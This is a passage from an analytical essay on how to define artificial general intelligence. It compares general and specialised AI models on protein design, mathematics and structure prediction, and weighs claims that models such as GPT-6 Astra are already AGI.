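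In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports that 18 of the 35 successes were with one target and only one was with another.

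A rate of 10.9% is useful, given that laboratories in early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that attached. But the experiment cannot show how much GPT-6.2 contributed, because specialised models wrote the sequences and removed designs that looked unpromising. Separating the contributions would require a comparison with no specialised help, or with the same help applied to another designer's shapes.

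RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) reports rates of 36 to 88%, depending on the target, for a newer specialist from the nonprofit Biohub. These figures come from separate experiments, and some targets are much easier than others, so they are not enough to rank the systems precisely. But they make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 is better than the best specialists at this task.

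GPT-6.2 had higher success rates when it modified existing antibodies or antibody-like proteins, which is probably easier than inventing new ones. It redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached. In another test, with pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still attached.

OpenAI has also tested a stronger internal model on MotifBench, a computer benchmark in which the task is to build a protein around a fixed fragment. According to 凤凰网, the internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In a test of predicting how a small molecule such as a drug fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%, according to oaoage. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

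A general model has thus beaten specialists on some protein tasks, which one would not expect from Goldfeder and colleagues' argument. However, these comparisons do not always use the latest specialists. The University of Washington, where RFdiffusion originated, announced a new specialised model a month before OpenAI's results, and UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) describes it as surpassing its predecessors. A fair test would give the internal model and the newest specialists the same targets in the same laboratory.

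### General models in mathematics

In mathematics, general models have overtaken systems that DeepMind built specifically for the subject. In 2024, two of these systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof searched for formal proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

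A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each entered a general language model that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's latest general model had set records on a range of mathematics and science tests.

The general models of 2025 had the benefit of another year's progress, so the two contests do not prove that generality itself helped. Google DeepMind had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems, which is a mild form of specialisation, but the model could still discuss law or write computer code. If generality made models much worse at mathematics, these models would probably not have overtaken systems built for mathematics alone.

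### Where specialists still win

Specialised programs still predict a protein's shape from its sequence better than general models do. The Calpha project asked four general models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, to write out the position of each amino acid in 180 proteins without tools. On the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match, the general models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22 on three sets of proteins, while a chain generated as a random walk scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialised program, averaged between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins. oaoage, which reports OpenAI's own results, also lists this task as a weakness of the GPT-6 models.

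The test without tools is harsh, because a model has to write hundreds of coordinates with no way to calculate them, which no person could do either. But it shows that a model can be good at designing proteins without being good at predicting how they fold, so a general model's abilities may be uneven even within one field.

Calpha is also a test of what Goldfeder and colleagues called internal specialisation. It combines the general model with two specialised ones. One reads the amino acid sequence, the other generates the shape, and all information between them passes through the general model. Liu and colleagues compared this with connecting the two specialists directly. They found no clear difference for proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids, but for proteins of 300 to 600, Calpha was worse on all three sets, by 0.025 to 0.16 on the TM-score.

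The two systems were trained differently, so the general model may not be the cause of the gap. But the general model didn't improve the predictions in any of the comparisons. The direct connection needs about six billion parameters, while Calpha needs about fifteen billion. Someone who only wants to predict how proteins fold is better off with the specialised models, which are smaller and at least as accurate.

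### Cost and peak performance

Arguments for specialisation often confuse which system is best at a task with which is cheapest. If developers can spend whatever they like, it is almost a matter of logic that the best specialist is never worse at its task than the best general model. They can copy the general model, train the copy further on that task, and keep the further training only if it improves performance.

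In practice, specialised models have limited budgets, and a company can spend far more on a general model because it can sell the same model to everyone. This may be partly why general models overtook AlphaProof. A specialised model made from a copy of a general one inherits its general training, so its success is weak evidence against generality.

OpenAI's biology products illustrate this. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model the company trained on proteins. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company launched GPT-Rosalind, which it designed to reason better in fields such as biochemistry and genomics. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% and the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities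 to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), a later version incorporated the general GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use skills. The company still considered a specialised product worth selling in September 2026, two months before it published the GPT-6 results.

Which kind of system costs less depends on how many tasks the user has. In the example with 100 tasks, a laboratory that needs only one would pay 10 units for a specialist and 505 for the generalist. A company that needs all 100 would save nearly half by choosing the generalist. A small specialist is also usually cheaper to run, which matters to someone who wants to predict the structures of millions of proteins.

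A general system has its greatest advantage in tasks too rare to justify building a specialist. Nobody will build an AI system just to translate one family's recipes and adjust them for a smaller oven. Much everyday work consists of unusual combinations of tasks like this, so a general system would still be useful even if every common task had an excellent specialist.

A general model can also run specialised programs. If a user asks for the shape of a protein, the model can call AlphaFold, check that the input makes sense, and explain the result. The model would then be about as accurate as AlphaFold on that task, even though its own parameters contained little knowledge of how proteins fold. Goldfeder and colleagues want people to engineer the coordination between specialists, but a general model could do some of this itself. Whether using AlphaFold counts as the model's own ability to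 predict protein structures depends on whether the definition of AGI lets a system use tools, as people do in most of their work.

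## Is general intelligence defined well enough to aim at?

Definitions of AGI differ on basic matters as well as on details such as whether a system may use tools. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by two questions. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. A system could meet one definition and fall far short of another, so anyone who says that people cannot aim at general intelligence has to say which definition they mean.

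### Success in every computable environment

The broadest definition is also the most exact. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time and win half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess.

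Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all such environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

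Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

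Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, chess, and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This program would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. They are unsure how well people would do. Much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from the senses, and they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

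Nobody can calculate *K* exactly in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter answer this objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. For example, mathematicians can define a random sequence as one without any regularity, even though no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

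A more serious problem is that *K* depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Changing the language alters *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long file, but in the formula a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

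Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable reference machine can give any agent a score near zero. Their proof uses an environment that never gives any reward after the first action that agent would take, but gives full reward after any other first action. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it receives 99.9% of the total weight. The agent then scores at most 0.001, while agents that begin differently score at least 0.999. The proof applies even to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that a suitable reference machine can bring the score of any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as one likes.

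These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to find a natural reference machine, which failed because the required mathematical solution does not exist. Hutter thus helped to show that his own measure gives a ranking only after somebody has chosen a language. The formula still defines universal intelligence precisely, but the definition depends partly on human judgement.

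### Learning quickly from little

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. These adjustments are needed because developers can produce high skill at almost any task by adding enough knowledge or training data. Suppose two people take the same 50 lessons in Portuguese and end up equally fluent, but one already spoke Spanish. By Chollet's definition, the person who didn't speak Spanish showed more intelligence.

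The ARC Prize Foundation applies Chollet's ideas to AGI and runs tests based on them. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This definition covers only skills humans can acquire, so developers do not have to imagine abilities that no person has.

The definition is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows how to compare a childhood with trillions of words of text. It also separates intelligence from skill so sharply that a surgeon who lost the ability to learn anything new would count as having very little intelligence, however well she still operated. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

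### Matching an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their framework uses the theory of human abilities that Ilić and Gignac had tried on language models. It has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

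| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

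GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, which means that neither could reliably learn something in one conversation and still know it later. A person with that disability could hold very few jobs, but a model loses only 10 points for it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also looks for an alternative to the plain average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero overall.

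A total of 57% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of what an educated adult does. The table's separate rows are more useful, because they show weaknesses that developers can work on. But the rows come from studies of how people differ, and Ilić and Gignac's results suggest that some rows may not correspond to separate abilities in a machine.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, sets out a similar framework. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and the control of behaviour through planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. For each faculty, researchers would give the same private tasks to an AI system and a representative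 sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of adults the system beats. The system could use its built-in tools, and people would work under the same conditions.

Comparing a system's scores with those of a real sample of people improves on the vague phrase "human-level". Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median on even one of ten faculties has a significant weakness. By that standard, most people have one too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly typical of mental tests, and scores followed a bell curve, the proportion would be one in 11. A machine could therefore score below the median on some faculties and still be as versatile as most adults.

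So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has practical appeal because employers, governments and workers care whether machines can do people's jobs, and it doesn't require a theory of the mind.

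"Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of occupations, and a system could meet the definition by one measure but not another. The set of valuable tasks also changes as machines improve. Before electronic computers, companies and governments employed large numbers of people to do arithmetic. Once machines could do it for almost nothing, arithmetic by hand was no longer worth paying for, and people moved to other work. If AI has the same effect on other tasks, a system could keep getting better without ever outperforming people at most of the work they still do for pay. Fixing the list of jobs at some date, such as 2020, would solve this problem.

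A definition that covers all paid work includes nursing, building and cleaning, so it requires robots as well as software. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical work, and say that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore reach 100% in their framework without being able to do physical tasks such as changing a bed.

### Three tests for a definition

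Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal for AI research should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They conclude that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They argue that universal intelligence is not feasible for any finite system. Definitions that refer to human abilities are inconsistent, because they apply the word "general" to a limited range of abilities. OpenAI's definition is not assessable, because it would require an ever-growing set of tests.

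Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, and one agent can score higher than another even if neither can reach the maximum. The first objection treats this measure as a target that must be fully reached. The objection has more force against someone who says they will build a universally intelligent machine.

The charge of inconsistency depends on using "general" to mean "universal", which is not what it usually means. A general hospital, for example, does not treat every possible illness. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, and that people who regard humans as general may aim too low by trying only to imitate them. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but a developer trying to build a system that can do everything an educated adult can has a coherent target, whatever we call it.

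The demand for assessment is the most important of the three for developers, who cannot steer towards a goal unless they can tell whether they are getting closer. OpenAI's definition is vague on this point, but no vaguer than many ordinary goals. Economists estimate inflation from a sample of prices, and researchers could similarly estimate progress from a sample of jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's wording twice in their table of failed definitions, under two different names, and fault it for inconsistency in one place and for difficulty of assessment in the other. They note that a definition may have several faults, but how they sort the definitions is evidently a matter of judgement.

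Goldfeder and colleagues call their own goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and can also adapt to tasks outside the human range "that have utility". They measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and do not want to tie progress to human performance.

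SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. To measure how quickly a system learns, researchers still have to choose what it should learn and how well it must do a task before it counts as having learned it. To confirm that it can exceed humans at any human task, they would face the same endless list of tasks as with OpenAI's definition. For tasks outside the human range, SAI depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument.

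How utility is defined greatly affects what a developer would build. If it means economic value, predicting the shapes of industrial enzymes counts, but translating whale songs may not. It is also impossible to judge the usefulness of a task that no one has conceived of. SAI is more vulnerable to the argument from human narrowness than the definitions it would replace, because it adds tasks beyond human ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require only what educated people already do.

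### One number for many abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as that capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. They object to measuring it on a single scale because it comes in degrees along a vast number of dimensions. Combining these into one score requires deciding how to divide up the tasks and how much each should count. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different number.

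Hendrycks and colleagues' framework gives each area a weight of 10%, but no experiment could establish that each deserves exactly that much. GPT-5 would score 100% if all the weight went to mathematics and zero if it all went to storing memories.

But some comparisons do not depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas and better in seven, so no choice of weights could rank GPT-4 higher. Leike and Hutter proved, however, that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Progress towards general intelligence can therefore be quite clear within a chosen range of tasks, but it is not well defined across all possible tasks.

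Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that few humans would make. They think it may never pass through a stage of roughly human intelligence. Their example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. A 2019 study found that such programs were responding consistently to real features that people cannot detect, though critics often take the mistakes as proof that the programs have no real grasp of the images. Nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

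One absurd mistake is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say one impressive success, such as a high IQ score, is likewise weak evidence for it. IQ scores are informative about people because a general factor links their abilities, but that factor may not link the same abilities in a machine.

### General relative to which tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove mathematically that nothing is an AGI in an absolute sense. In his framework, a claim that a system is an AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and the time, memory and other resources the system may use. If any of these is missing, the claim is neither true nor false.

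The proof that generality depends on the mix of tasks is short. A system that is good at one task and bad at another counts as general if the mix contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second. This is correct but shows little, since nobody would test for general intelligence with a single task. A more interesting result would show whether a system could be general on one reasonable mix of many tasks and narrow on another.

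Majumdar's theorem does not support his further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into something that is not one, because the theorem requires a larger change. Suppose a system may fail on up to 5% of tasks and currently fails on 1%. The mix has to shift by at least four percentage points towards tasks it fails on to push it over the limit. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that was already on the borderline, as with any pass mark.

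He also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This follows from a classic theorem in computer science, and much the same is true of nearly every interesting question about what programs do, including whether they will ever print the word "hello". But programmers still learn a great deal about software by testing it, and the theorem doesn't rule out good evidence about whether a particular system is an AGI.

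Majumdar's central demand is still reasonable. Whether a system is general depends on the comparison, just as a tall jockey may be short for a basketball player. But height is real, and so is the range of tasks a system can do. The statement "this system can do 90% of the tasks on this list, with these tools, in an hour each" has a definite meaning, and developers can aim to make it true.

### Aiming at a target with a blurred edge

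Some of the disagreement over AGI is ordinary vagueness, which doesn't make a goal much less useful. Nobody can say exactly how many failures would disqualify a system that can do nearly everything an educated adult can. Similarly, there is no precise point at which a recovering patient becomes healthy, but doctors know which direction to work in and can recognise clear cases of health and illness.

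In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by how broad and how capable they are, with the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet. He concludes that the three measure separate quantities. More evidence about a machine will therefore not make them agree.

Aguilera Briones then examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five kinds of definition he considers, only the kind based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human mental abilities and efficient learning did not, and the result for economic definitions was unclear without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using sources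 from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts are tentative and partly out of date.

"General intelligence" has several meanings, which is a problem for public debate but does not show that the term is empty. Developers can choose one. However loosely a company talks about AGI, its design target comes from training data, rewards and tests, which have to be specific enough for a computer to use. Developers may choose something easy to measure and neglect the rest, but that would be a bad choice among several available targets.

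Where the line for AGI is drawn matters much more when crossing it has legal consequences. Contracts can give a company different rights once AGI exists, and laws may impose new duties. Aguilera Briones therefore wants institutions to ask who wrote a definition, who can change it, and who profits from the verdict. A company with an interest in the answer may still be right, but its interest is a good reason to have someone else check.

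### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, when the best models were much weaker. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 prompted the most prominent claims so far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Both men's companies benefit from enthusiasm about AI.

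*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted, but the society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The older proposals include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and an "employment test", in which it has to do the jobs that people do for pay.

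Astra's results are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

These percentages alone do not show where Astra is strong or weak compared with people. A score of 41% on a very hard test may be higher than nearly any human could get, while 97% on an easy one may be unimpressive. Burnell and colleagues' method would address this by giving people the same tasks, but many AI benchmarks lack reliable human scores. The AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence.

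People making claims about AGI can also confuse one system's achievements with another's. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra wrote it in formal language and verified it. The result shows what OpenAI's best system can do, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found the proof.

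It is still an open question whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional work. Even an excellent score would cover only work that someone can do at a computer.

### Games without instructions

Astra's most relevant result for Chollet's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn how each game works, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. The best AI models at the time scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's launch paper.

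Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The other also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around Astra.

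OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher numbers, but its argument is sound. The harness let the model remember its own thoughts, as human players could, and did not supply any solutions. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, but this one probably gives a fairer comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent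 when handed a calculator.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, improved both results in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 100% with the more generous harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the same month, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) described users' complaints about the model's failures. Faisal also reports that a small team, Tufa Labs, won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline.

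On 96% of levels, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. It wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to plan moves. At least in games like these, language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen.

Counting actions measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency, because it leaves out what the model learned before its first move. Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games also test only a small sample of human skills, and players need no knowledge of law, medicine or how to calm a frightened child. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize itself warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. The foundation designed the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so a perfect score shows that this test no longer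 detects a gap, though one may remain elsewhere.

### Language models and the physical world

The most careful argument that AGI already exists came before Astra, in a comment that *Nature* published in February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. In it, Eddy Keming Chen and three other San Diego scholars argued that current language models qualify. They said that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every subject, because then no person would have it.

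Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of large claims about AI, published a reply rejecting their conclusion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2018 remark in which he described the intelligence people saw in such systems as "overattribution". He is also a co-author of Hendrycks' definition, under which GPT-5, released only six months before the *Nature* comment, scored 57% and could not store new memories.

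Chen and colleagues are right that a fair standard must be one that people can meet, but a gap in a machine's abilities can matter more than a person's ignorance of number theory. A person who does not know number theory can usually learn some, whereas a model that cannot retain what it learns lacks an ability that people use in almost every job. How much this gap matters depends on whether general intelligence is defined by what a system can do today or by what it can learn to do, and the two sides have different definitions in mind.

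Marcus has at least said what would change his mind. With the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he drew up ten very different tasks, and they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society reports that he referred to this list when responding to Huang. A fixed list keeps either side from moving the threshold after seeing the results.

LeCun objects on different grounds. In July 2026 he again contrasted AI's abilities in language with its abilities in robots and cars. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have spent many years and used enormous amounts of data developing self-driving cars. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related point with the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. They accuse Chen and colleagues of treating language alone as enough for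 intelligence, although people can also adapt to kitchens they have never seen.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so machines can drive, at least where their makers have prepared for it. But these are specialised systems that learned to drive very differently from a teenager. They are therefore good evidence of machine intelligence if it is defined by performance at particular tasks, but poor evidence if it is defined by quick learning. Moravec's paradox would also suggest that a model that scores nearly 98% on research-level mathematics may still be unable to help wash dishes.

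Whether this gap disqualifies a system from being an AGI depends on the definition. Demis Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which seems to leave out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it explicitly because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that, of the 16 human abilities in a standard list, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas omit six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and the control of movement.

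The distinction between mind and body is hard to apply to a task like clearing a table. A robot may fail because its fingers are too clumsy, or because it does not understand that a full glass will spill if it tips. The second failure is cognitive by any ordinary standard. To separate the two, a tester could let a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can clear the table and the AI cannot, the robot's body is not the obstacle.

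## Can a system built and trained by people outdo them?

Whichever definition of AGI developers choose, they have to turn it into something a computer can use, such as a formula for the goal, examples to learn from, or rewards for good results. People supply all of these, and their limits might pass into the system. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats her remark as an early doubt about systems like today's language models.

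### What people contribute

Roitblat's complaint about "anthropogenic debt", the machine's dependence on human choices, is a detailed modern version of Lovelace's. He lists 17 things that people contribute when a language model solves a problem, from the training data to the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters.

The lengths of these lists are a poor guide to how much each side contributed. The single entry covers billions of numbers, which hold everything the model has learned about law, chemistry or French. Setting the number of layers puts no knowledge of those subjects into the model.

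Some human choices do narrow a system. In a Bongard problem, six drawings share a feature that six others lack, and the solver has to say what it is. The feature could be anything visible. Roitblat describes a 2018 program by Kharagorgiev, who trained a network on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. The program did fairly well, but only because Kharagorgiev had turned the open-ended problem into a choice between two drawings, one of which belonged with a group. Roitblat reasonably gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit.

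Roitblat is less convincing about a 2024 trial that compared a language model working alone with physicians, some of whom could consult the same model. He attributes the difference in results to the prompt, because the researchers spent a long time refining the one for the model alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. A better prompt may well explain why one way of using the model beat another, but this prompt gave general instructions for making a diagnosis and did not contain the diagnoses themselves.

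Roitblat also doubts that models can find a new way of looking at a problem. His example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long, but the colours of the squares give a quicker answer. Each domino covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. Roitblat grants that a model could repeat this argument because people have published it, but in 2025 he predicted that current models would fail at such problems that nobody had yet solved.

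### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce AGI

Roitblat leaves room for future inventions. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes further and claims to prove that no practical method can build a human-like intelligence by learning from human data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program *A*, below a certain length, that satisfies

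Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better than that. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than a fixed inverse power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². The engineer doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Because the standard is very low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be impressive.

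The proof connects this task to one that computer scientists already consider hard. Suppose you receive strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. You know that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

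Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. The engineer could run it on the labelled strings and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. The engineer could therefore use the method to solve the hard problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

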